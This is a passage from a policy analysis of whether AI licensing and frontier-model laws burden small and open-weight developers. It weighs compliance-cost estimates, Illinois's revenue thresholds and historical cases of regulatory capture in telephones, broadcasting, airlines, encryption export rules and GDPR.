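*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives an estimate of a similar order of magnitude for New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill as it stood that June and estimate the work needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, less than 0.6% of the $100 million a model had to cost to be covered. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, and staff hours leave out an outside auditor's fees. Still, Rinehart opposed the bill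 and had no obvious reason to choose a method that made compliance look cheap.

The much higher figures in circulation mostly concern other rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites a 2021 estimate that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. It also cites a figure of €400,000 for some types of system. These are costs for AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, and are weak evidence about the cost of compliance when training a frontier model. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites research finding that such costs weigh most on small and medium-sized firms. That finding fits the pattern in the table, but the paper's own experiments did not measure these costs.

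*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Mistral said it would follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, while Meta, which is far richer, declined. This is also some evidence that cost was not the main obstacle, since otherwise one would expect the opposite.

None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting for a decision, which could matter most under a licence. The annual payroll of €41 million in The Future Society's estimate is about €3.4 million a month. If a regulator took one month to decide and the staff had nothing else to do, the delay would cost four times as much as all the compliance work on a model of 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with other projects would lose less, but small developers usually have only one project. A legal deadline for decisions might be worth more to them than a cut in fees.

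### What happens when a company crosses the line

A company exempted for being small loses the exemption when it grows. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it tries to enter the frontier tier. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is and who pays for compliance, and the blueprint specifies neither.

The table shows what changes at each threshold in the Senate-passed version of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

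| Duty of a developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
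| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| File a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee | No | Yes |

A developer's status depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, and the audit duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the 90-day clause is in the signed law. If a start-up's revenue passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor from 1 April. Finding one may be difficult, since few firms are qualified to audit frontier AI and the established companies will already have hired them.

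The fee could also favour incumbents. Under the Senate's text, each large developer pays a "pro rata share" of the state's cost of administering the law, but the text does not specify how to divide that cost. If the agency divides it equally, a company with $510 million in revenue will pay as much as Google, whereas dividing it by revenue would make the smaller company's share tiny.

These costs are tolerable for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. A $5 million compliance bill would be 1% of its revenue, and the Illinois law cannot stop it from releasing a model. A licence would make crossing the threshold much more burdensome, because the company would then need permission to release models. A threshold based on compute alone would be even worse for newcomers, who could reach it before they had earned anything. Legislators could ease the transition by phasing in duties over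 two or three years, but a dangerous model would then face lighter rules while its developer was growing.

Some rules written for hosted models may even burden open-weight developers less. Khan points out that incident reporting is designed for deployments the developer can observe. Once the weights are public, the developer will hear about few incidents and so have few to report. She regards this as a gap in coverage.

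### Costs that reach exempt developers

For exempt companies that build on someone else's model, the supplier's compliance costs are the smallest concern. If the supplier spread The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million for a very large model over a thousand business customers, each would pay €1,400. Delay would hurt them more, and the worst outcome would be for the supplier to stop publishing weights.

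Duties on the supplier can also save its customers money, because one thorough test of a base model may spare hundreds of companies from doing their own. Teichmann (2026) argues for dividing duties along the supply chain according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, with the companies that train foundation models responsible for transparency and safety at that stage. Under the EU's exemption, an open developer does not have to supply documentation to businesses that use its model, so a small company that needs the information for its own compliance may have to produce it at its own expense.

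The state laws create a different problem for people who modify models. Illinois counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ threshold. If that includes the original developer's compute, a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model above the threshold on one computer has arguably trained a frontier model and owes the state a transparency report. A court would probably reject that reading, since the hobbyist used almost none of the compute. The question will matter in practice once somebody publishes the weights of a model that large, and the states could settle it by adopting something like the EU's one-third test.

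### When an exemption encourages openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how an exemption for open models would change what developers release. In the model, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a specialised use. A regulator first sets how open the AI model must be to qualify for the exemption. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the maker chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving the AI model. Improvements cost less when it is more open. A maker that falls short of the required openness pays a fixed regulatory cost.

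The maker opens its model far enough to qualify only if that cost, *p*, is greater than what it would lose:

*p* > θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here θ is the required openness, and α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it. The maker's losses are its share of the revenue from a closed model (δα₁) and the cost of preparing an open release (α₀). Its gains are a better reputation (εα₁) and savings on hosting (cα₁).

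Suppose θ and δ are both 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01, and the specialist improves the model so little that both performance figures are 1. The regulatory cost must then exceed 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01), or 0.67. For a model that performs five times as well, it must exceed 3.35, because the maker of a better model gives up more by opening it.

Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome. If the regulatory cost is too low for the openness required, the maker keeps its model closed and pays, which leaves both companies worse off without increasing openness. If the cost and the required openness are both very high, the maker may not release the model at all. Between these extremes, regulation can leave both companies better off than they would be without it if the model is weak, while if the model is strong, it can increase openness and help the specialist, but only by leaving the maker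 worse off.

This suggests that the EU's exemption will change few important decisions. Saving €30,000 will not persuade a company to give away a model that earns millions, and the exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly where releasing a model openly costs its maker the most. A federal licence that exempted open models would be a far stronger incentive to release them, because they would not have to wait for a licence.

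The model has only one maker, so its results cannot show whether an exemption brings new competitors into the market. It also treats openness as generally beneficial and leaves out the risks a licence is supposed to reduce, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Data that would settle the matter

Better evidence should start to arrive in 2027. The Senate's version of the Illinois law requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which would show how many newcomers reach the upper tier each year. If developers also reported their training compute confidentially, officials could check whether an unusual number of models were trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be a sign that companies found the rule costly enough to avoid.

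From 2028, Illinois could ask large developers what they paid their auditors and how many hours their own staff spent. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $2 million bill would be 0.4% of revenue and hard to call a barrier, but at $50 million, or 10% of revenue, the critics would be right that the cost is one. The state should record first-year costs separately, because newcomers have to set up systems that incumbents already have.

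Release decisions are harder to study, because a company can keep a model closed for many reasons. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below a threshold, before and after a rule took effect, much as economists have done with the EU's privacy law. They would need to record whether each developer published its weights, how long it waited and whether it withheld the model from certain places.

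Measuring the burden of a licence would require data on how long applicants wait for a decision, which no state law can provide. If Congress passes the MONITOR Act or something like it, the regulator could publish each application's waiting time and outcome, along with the developer's size and whether it planned to release the model's weights. Within a year or two, anyone could see whether small and open developers waited longer than large closed ones with similar models.

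## Capture in telephones, broadcasting and aviation

No AI licensing agency has existed long enough to produce such records, so critics of licensing turn to older industries. Gurley's talk drew on telecommunications. Erickson's column in The Alpena News warns against federal approval of AI models by citing the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which approved no new major airline in 40 years. These cases illustrate how a rule about entry can end up protecting existing companies. They can't establish how often that happens, because critics picked them for having gone badly and nobody has counted how many licensing systems went the same way.

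### Telephones

The Bell company, later AT&T, lost its main patents in 1893 and 1894, and many companies entered the market to compete with it. Thierer (1994), in *Unnatural Monopoly*, counts more than 3,000 competitors soon after 1900. By 1907 they ran about half of the local telephone business. AT&T's average return on investment fell from 46% in the late 1800s to 8% in 1906, while the number of telephones per 1,000 Americans rose from 4.8 in 1895 to 82 in 1910.

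Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president again in 1907, wanted a single national system controlled by AT&T. He bought up competitors. He also accepted state regulation, which the company had long resisted, because the public would not have tolerated an unregulated monopoly. He wrote in the 1910 annual report that competition and regulation "are inconsistent with each other, and cannot be had at the same time".

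The purchases drew the attention of federal antitrust officials. In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, AT&T promised to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying independent telephone companies, and to connect the remaining ones to its own lines. The agreement helped the independents less than it appeared to. Officials let AT&T buy a system if it sold one of equal size, so the two sides swapped territory until each had local monopolies. Interconnection also removed the independents' reason to build a rival long-distance network. Many state regulators then refused to let a company put up lines where another already operated, which worked as an entry licence and gave AT&T most of what Vail had asked for.

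Thierer, writing in the journal of the free-market Cato Institute, blames government for nearly all of this. He says less about a problem regulators could see, which was that before interconnection, customers of competing companies could not call each other and a shop might need two telephones. Officials who wanted one system were not necessarily trying to favour AT&T, though AT&T benefited.

AT&T also controlled what customers could attach to the telephone. Its tariffs, the terms it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned any device the telephone company had not supplied. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Its maker, which had sold more than 125,000 since 1921, complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC took seven years to reject the complaint, including four years of inaction after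 the final hearing.

In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC's decision. The FCC had found that the cup did no physical harm to the network. It only made the user's voice quieter and less clear, as did cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T allowed. In a footnote, the judges criticised a system in which AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while competitors had to wait for FCC approval. They called this "inherently unfair", especially when the agency was slow.

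AT&T rewrote its tariff but kept a broad ban, which it used against the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone to a two-way radio. It argued on engineering safety grounds that a company responsible for the whole network must have absolute control over every part, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC rejected this argument for lack of evidence. It faulted the ban for covering harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still block harmful equipment and set reasonable technical standards.

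The company then allowed outside equipment only through a protective connecting device, according to the website History of Computer Communications. Competitors complained to the FCC that the company still assumed their equipment would cause harm without showing that it did. The dispute ended in the late 1970s, almost thirty years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint. The FCC began to register equipment that passed published tests, and customers could plug it straight in. Equipment still needed approval before sale, but AT&T, which sold competing products, no longer had a say in it. An antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984.

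### Broadcasting

Licensing was easier to justify for radio than for telephones, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. But an agency that assigns frequencies also decides which technologies get enough spectrum to grow.

In the 1930s the engineer Edwin Armstrong developed FM radio, which sounded clearer than the AM stations that dominated broadcasting. In 1940 the FCC gave FM the band from 42 to 50 megahertz, taking one channel away from television. The radio company RCA, which owned the NBC network, was investing heavily in television and wanted as much spectrum for it as possible. By 1945 about 50 FM stations were on the air, and the public owned perhaps 400,000 receivers. That year the FCC moved FM to a band starting at 88 megahertz, and within a few years the old transmitters and receivers were useless.

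The FCC gave interference as its reason for moving FM to a higher band. The upper atmosphere can reflect radio signals back to earth far from their source, especially at lower frequencies. Kenneth Norton, a government expert on radio waves, predicted that distant FM stations would disrupt one another in the old band when solar activity next peaked. Armstrong and an industry panel of engineers disagreed, and Norton later admitted that part of his prediction had been wrong. Critics also asked why the FCC gave some of the vacated band to television, which tolerates interference less well than FM.

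Historians still disagree about the move. Lawrence Lessing, Armstrong's friend and biographer, blamed RCA and the AM networks in a 1956 book that shaped the popular account. Hugh Slotten, who studied the technical debate decades later, takes the engineers' worry about interference seriously. Gary Frost's 2010 history of early FM disputes the claim that RCA had tried to suppress the technology all along. The new band also had room for more than twice as many stations. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of intent as well as effect, so by their standard this is not a proven case of capture. Whatever the motive, the FM stations of 1945 lost their audience, and FM did not overtake AM until the late 1970s.

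The motive is clearer in cable television. Cable began as a shared antenna for towns with poor reception, and local broadcasters had little reason to object until cable companies started using microwave relays to bring in stations from distant cities. In 1962 the FCC refused to license such a relay in Wyoming because the extra channels might ruin the local station. Four years later it barred cable systems in the 100 largest markets from importing distant stations unless they could show at a hearing that this would serve the public.

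Broadcasters had asked for protection, but the FCC had its own reasons for limiting cable. It wanted every community to have a local station, and it was trying to build up new stations in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band, which many television sets received badly. It also thought it unfair that cable companies paid nothing for the programmes they carried. Many economists have read the rules as protection for broadcasters. Others think the FCC was defending its own plan for local television, which also suited broadcasters. The plan's factual basis was weak. In 1972 the economist Rolla Park found that cable would probably help UHF stations, because it delivered their pictures as clearly as those of other stations. The FCC relaxed the limits that year and dropped most of them in 1980.

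### Airlines

The airlines asked for their own regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). A lawyer for their trade association drafted the 1938 law that set it up, according to *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, a 1976 lecture by Levine, a law professor and former CAB attorney. The Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities and approved their fares. Air travel grew about 230-fold between 1939 and 1974. In that time the Board admitted no new trunk carrier (an airline for the main long-distance routes), and mergers reduced the original sixteen to ten, as Levine also records in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (1976).

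The Board could keep a company out without ruling against it. In 1966 World Airways applied to fly passengers across the country for $79. The Board put the application low on its list of hearings, then dismissed it under a rule that applications expired if it had not heard them within three years. When Levine gave the lecture, the regular fare was $174 and World had applied again, this time to charge $89.

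Freight companies had the same trouble. Bailey explains in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that an applicant had to prove its service met the "public convenience and necessity", so existing carriers could oppose new service on their routes. Without a certificate, Federal Express could fly only small aircraft. In 1975 it asked to use five larger ones, but the Board refused, and the company kept sending several small jets side by side on its busiest routes.

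The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare California's own airlines with regulated ones. In 1965 Levine found that the California airlines charged about half as much. Senate hearings in 1975 repeated the comparison using 1974 fares on two routes with similar traffic. The seating figures are for the same type of aircraft, a Boeing 727-200.

| | San Francisco–Los Angeles, on Pacific Southwest | Boston–Washington, on CAB-regulated airlines |
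|---|---|---|
| Distance | 338 miles | 399 miles |
| Fare | $18.75 | $41.67 |
| Fare per mile | 5.5 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Seats, and share filled | 158, 60% full | 121, 55% full (American Airlines) |
| Average passengers per flight | 95 | 67 |

Emptier planes explain $12 of the $23 difference in fares. A flight with 67 passengers paying $41.67 each earns about $2,800, which 95 passengers could cover at about $29 each. But the empty seats were themselves a result of regulation. Since airlines could not compete on price, they competed with frequent flights, extra legroom and champagne. This used up much of the money from high fares, so the Board's protection did not make the airlines especially profitable.

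Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, extended the comparison to 30 busy routes in 1972. He took the trunk airlines' own costs, adjusted them for fuller planes, denser seating and other efficiencies, and added a normal return on capital. Actual fares in 1969 were 20% to 95% higher than the fares he calculated. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, checked his work in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* (1977) and applied a modified method to the whole country. It found fares were too high by 52% in 1969 and by 22% in 1974, which cost passengers at least $1.4 billion a year.

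These estimates depend on how much discomfort passengers would accept. With the trunk airlines' roomier seating, the GAO's range fell to between 6% and 39%. A state commission oversaw fares in California, so the comparison is between strict and loose regulation. If anything, that makes the size of the gap more surprising.

Congress opened the industry to new airlines in October 1978, and the Board closed by the start of 1985. Bailey, a former member who helped dismantle it, cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than the old formula would have produced, saving passengers about $28 billion that year. Critics of such estimates reply that regulators might have changed the formula. Many of the airlines that entered after 1978 went bankrupt, and later mergers left four companies with most domestic traffic.

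Levine returned to the subject after deregulation in *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), which is awkward for people who cite the Board as proof of capture. Levine points out that if industries controlled their regulators, the airlines should have been able to save the Board, but most of them opposed the reform and lost. Levine suggests that legislators and agencies do try to serve the public, that private interests sometimes mislead them, and that they tend to correct such mistakes once somebody publicises them. This offers some reassurance to supporters of an AI licence, though the correction took forty years and came too late for the companies that the Board had turned away.

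### Economic licences and safety certificates

Erickson's precedent comes from the wrong aviation agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board. Amodei's comparison is with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, pilots and mechanics and has never had the Board's power over routes and fares.

The Civil Aeronautics Board issued economic licences based on whether the market needed another airline. It could therefore refuse a safe airline, and it counted an existing airline's loss of customers as a reason to do so. A safety certificate depends on whether a product meets a technical standard, so any number of companies can hold one, and a competitor's lost sales are legally irrelevant.

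Economic and safety licensing are easy to confuse because industries often defend economic licences on safety grounds. The 1958 aviation law required the CAB to promote safety. The GAO reported that studies had found no link between airlines' profits and their fatality rates, although one could argue that airlines with secure profits would spend more on maintenance. Even the airlines' trade association agreed that safety was no argument for or against economic regulation. When Congress abolished the CAB's economic controls, it left safety with the FAA, and accident rates continued to fall.

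None of the AI bills now before Congress would let officials refuse to license a model because the market already has enough models. The airline case is therefore good evidence against a kind of licence that these bills don't propose. A bill would come closer to that kind of licence if it let established developers object to a newcomer's application, or required the regulator to weigh a model's benefits against those of models already on sale.

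### The Boeing 737 MAX

Safety certification can fail too. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of this work. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a unit of Boeing employees was doing much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing was in a hurry to finish the 737 MAX because Airbus had brought out a more fuel-efficient competitor. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the early design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the system act on data from a single sensor. By then the FAA had handed much of the review to Boeing, and several officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

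The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A House committee that investigated them concluded in 2020 that the delegation system had created conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which about four in ten of Boeing's representatives said they had felt undue pressure. It also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

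Some of this was deception rather than capture. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and even an independent agency can be lied to. But the industry had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress granted it in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. That law came too late to affect the MAX's approval, though it shows that the industry was pressing for less direct oversight by the FAA.

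Boeing used its influence to get an easier review for itself, so this case supports the fear of weak rules more than the fear of barriers to entry. The certification system did favour Boeing over newcomers in one respect. Boeing could certify the MAX as an amendment to the first 737's 1967 approval, which exempted it from some newer requirements that a company with a completely new design would have had to meet.

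The FAA failed gravely over the MAX, but flying on American airlines remained extremely safe throughout. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, any capture of the agency looks weak, because the public was still better off with the FAA than it would have been without it.

### What carries over to AI

The table lists the features that made entry control harmful in these cases, or helped companies to influence the regulator.

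| Feature | Where it mattered | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce spectrum | FM and television wanted the same frequencies | No. One developer's model does not stop another's from working |
| Price control | Cheap newcomers threatened the fares and rates that regulators had set | No. None of the proposals sets prices |
| A test of public need | Airlines; cable systems in large cities | Not in the current bills |
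| A single network | AT&T could refuse to connect competitors' devices | Mostly no, though many developers depend on a few cloud companies |
| Established companies sell while newcomers wait | Hush-A-Phone; World Airways | Probably, if models already on the market may stay there |
| Delegated expertise | Boeing's employees approved Boeing's work | Yes, and perhaps more than in aviation |

An agency that keeps prices high has to keep out companies willing to charge less, so the CAB had a reason to turn down World Airways even if no airline had lobbied it. An AI regulator would have no such reason to turn applicants down, but it might still be slow, and the Hush-A-Phone judges saw that delay alone can favour the company already selling. The testing deadline in OpenAI's blueprint would prevent such delay, but the stricter proposals could hardly copy it without defeating the purpose of a licence.

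AI companies know far more about their models than any government does. The FAA could at least check Boeing's claims against decades of accident investigations and well-tested engineering standards, whereas CAISI lacks agreed tests for some of the main dangers. Several proposals would have outside evaluators assess the models, which is better than letting a company's employees approve its products. But if developers pay the evaluators, as Anthropic's October draft allows, an evaluator with three possible customers has reason not to upset any of them.

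The dangerous version of MCAS was a revision of one that officials had already considered. Developers of hosted models also revise them constantly, and the licensing proposals have hardly addressed when a revision would need a new approval. Requiring approval for every update would leave small companies waiting for much of the year, while requiring it for only a few would let an established developer use an old approval for a very different model, as Boeing did with its 1967 certificate.

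For open-weight developers, Carterfone is probably the most useful precedent. AT&T's tariff allowed or barred devices according to who supplied them, and the FCC replaced that rule with a test of whether a device caused harm. A licensing condition that only hosted models can meet resembles the old tariff if open models are no more dangerous. If they are more dangerous, the analogy fails, and their danger is harder to assess than that of a telephone attachment. Engineers could measure everything a Carterfone did to the line, and a customer could unplug one that caused trouble.

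Aviation also has a precedent for treating hobbyists differently. The FAA lets people build and fly their own aircraft without the design approval that Boeing needs, provided they do not carry paying passengers. It can allow this because a badly built home-made aeroplane mostly endangers the people in it. The same reasoning supports an exemption for small AI developers only while their models can do little damage to other people.

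## How encryption, privacy and software security rules treated small developers

Software is more like an AI model than aircraft or telephones are, because anyone with a copy can make more and send them abroad at almost no cost. American rules on encryption and European rules on privacy and software security affected people who published software freely or built small businesses on it. Large companies opposed many of these rules, so the cases show how a law can affect small developers even when incumbents did not ask for it.

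### The encryption licence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but they needed a government licence to export the strong kind. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for Congress, the government wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption because it made foreign messages harder for US intelligence agencies to read. The government also wanted to see and influence commercial products before they reached the world market. The State Department, which handled applications until late 1996, could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision.

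From 1992, mass-market software could avoid most US export controls on encryption if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try one by one. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on ordinary computers. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy from suppliers outside the United States.

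The conditions for the exemption also suited closed software. A product had to use one of two encryption methods owned by RSA Data Security, so its developer needed a deal with that company. Users also had to be unable to alter the encryption, which nobody who publishes source code, the human-readable text of a program, can guarantee. When officials moved a product to the Commerce Department's lighter rules, they usually moved only the object code, the version a machine runs. They kept the source code on the list of munitions because people could modify it more easily. An AI regulator might give a similar reason for treating open weights more strictly than a hosted model.

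These rules favoured closed products, but they are a poor example of capture. The National Research Council's study found that export controls were damaging American industry and recommended making 56-bit products easy to export, Tech Monitor reported. The computer industry also fought the Clipper Chip, a related 1993 plan to encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of every key. Only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favourable, according to New America's 2015 history of the dispute. Apple, IBM and Microsoft joined privacy groups in objecting, as did RSA Data Security, although the export exemption had brought it customers.

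Companies did not always object publicly. Software vendors told the National Research Council that they had reason not to, because the officials they would be criticising also decided their applications. AI companies that depend on informal clearance from the US government are in a similar position, so their silence about a rule may not mean they like it.

### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the rule of 2000

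Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, finished an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 and gave it to friends. Somebody posted it online, and it spread around the world. Federal prosecutors then spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported it, a possible felony. They closed the case in January 1996 and declined to explain why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes a prosecutor warning that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first".

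Zimmermann was never charged, but a three-year investigation is a heavy burden for someone who gives a program away. A company could have treated the legal bills as a business expense and sold a weaker version abroad in the meantime. The rules were also easy to get around. After 1996 they covered source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book, so in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped its code to Europe on paper, and volunteers scanned it.

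Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence requirement in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, and at first said the same of the academic paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs.

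The judges' main objections were to how the licence worked:

- Officials could refuse whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, which hardly limited them at all.
- They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline disappeared if they referred the application to the President.
- A disappointed applicant could not go to court.

The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool, because most people who download an encryption program want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code.

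*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it as settling the question. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the regulations before the rehearing. In 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. It held that the First Amendment protects source code but that national security can outweigh that protection.

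An open-weight developer probably could not rely on either case to defeat an AI licensing requirement. Nobody reads a model's weights to learn the ideas in them, so weights are closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* judges declined to rule on. Congress could also avoid most of the defects the judges found by requiring definite criteria, a short deadline for the regulator and judicial review. A small developer would benefit from all three even if weights turned out not to be speech.

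The government relented in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone publish encryption source code online without review if they charged no royalty for products built on it. They had to email the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted the code, a task the Bureau expected to take about five minutes. They did not have to screen downloads, and posting the code did not count as knowingly sending it to a forbidden country. Many closed products still needed a technical review, though a company could export to non-government customers after 30 days unless told otherwise.

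The new rule moved open-source developers from the strictest treatment to the lightest. It no longer required them to control their software after publication, which they had no way to do. Officials could accept this because strong encryption was already available abroad and another free copy made little difference. A regulator could justify the same rule for an open model that adds little to what people can already do, but would find it much harder to justify for one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

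### What the EU's privacy law did to apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the European Union on 25 May 2018. It requires companies that handle personal data to have a legal basis for doing so, keep the data secure, and let people see and delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. Companies don't need a licence, but some compliance costs, such as legal advice and a data protection officer, are fixed and so take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue.

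In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches then fell by 47.2%. The researchers often discovered apps months after launch, which would have led them to undercount recent launches, so they compared only apps found within the same number of quarters after launch.

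The apps that disappeared had few users, so consumers lost little. The apps that were never launched may have mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as much as the number of launches, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed and that the higher cost discouraged successful apps as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting any gain in privacy.

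In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), disputed the study within days, arguing in *Response* that Google removed many of the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it had begun a separate purge of apps that broke its privacy rules. Google Play lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its total in the following quarters. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to have removed a third of the world's Android apps.

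This seriously weakens the finding about apps that disappeared. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because launches also dropped by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge didn't affect. But the decline began before May 2018 on both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or there may have been other causes, such as Apple's 2017 ban on apps made from commercial templates. The survey is better evidence that the law put off some developers, though it can't show how many worldwide. None of these figures measures developers' size, so a loss of small apps is only indirect evidence of a loss of small companies.

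### Why large suppliers gained ground

In a second study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase was among suppliers that used personal data.

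Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. In a hypothetical market, three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 websites, which gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If the largest still serves 50 but the others fall to 24 and 11, total use drops 15% and the measure rises 16%, to 0.44. These changes are close to the ones in the study, but here the largest supplier gained no customers, and its share grew only because its competitors shrank.

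Websites probably favour large suppliers because a website has to answer for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. Checking each supplier takes time, and a well-known company with a large legal department looks safer than a start-up. An AI licence could make businesses similarly cautious when they choose a model. Even without a rule against open weights, a bank might prefer a model from a company whose approval looks secure.

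The trade publication AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* names Google and Facebook as the winners. "Short term" matters here, because Janßen and colleagues note that the fall in the use of suppliers proved temporary. The study it covers has a stronger design than the app study in one respect, because it measures a change within a week, when few other causes could have been at work. But it can't show whether small suppliers were worse off years later.

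Google and Facebook gained this advantage without asking for it, from a law that American technology companies had lobbied hard against while it was in draft. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied amendments word for word from companies' papers. In March 2019 the *Observer* reported on leaked documents that described Facebook's efforts to enlist politicians against data protection laws, including the GDPR.

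### Facebook's calls for regulation

The same month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new internet rules in the *Washington Post*. He proposed regulating harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of data between services, and said it would be good for the internet if more countries adopted rules like the GDPR. Facebook later asked Congress, in paid advertisements, to update internet regulation.

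Critics suspected a change of tactics. Facebook was under heavy pressure after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of users, and some rules were probably coming anyway. By asking for them, the company could influence their content. Facebook published its ideas on content regulation in February 2020. Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, rejected them as inadequate and said Facebook should adapt to Europe's rules.

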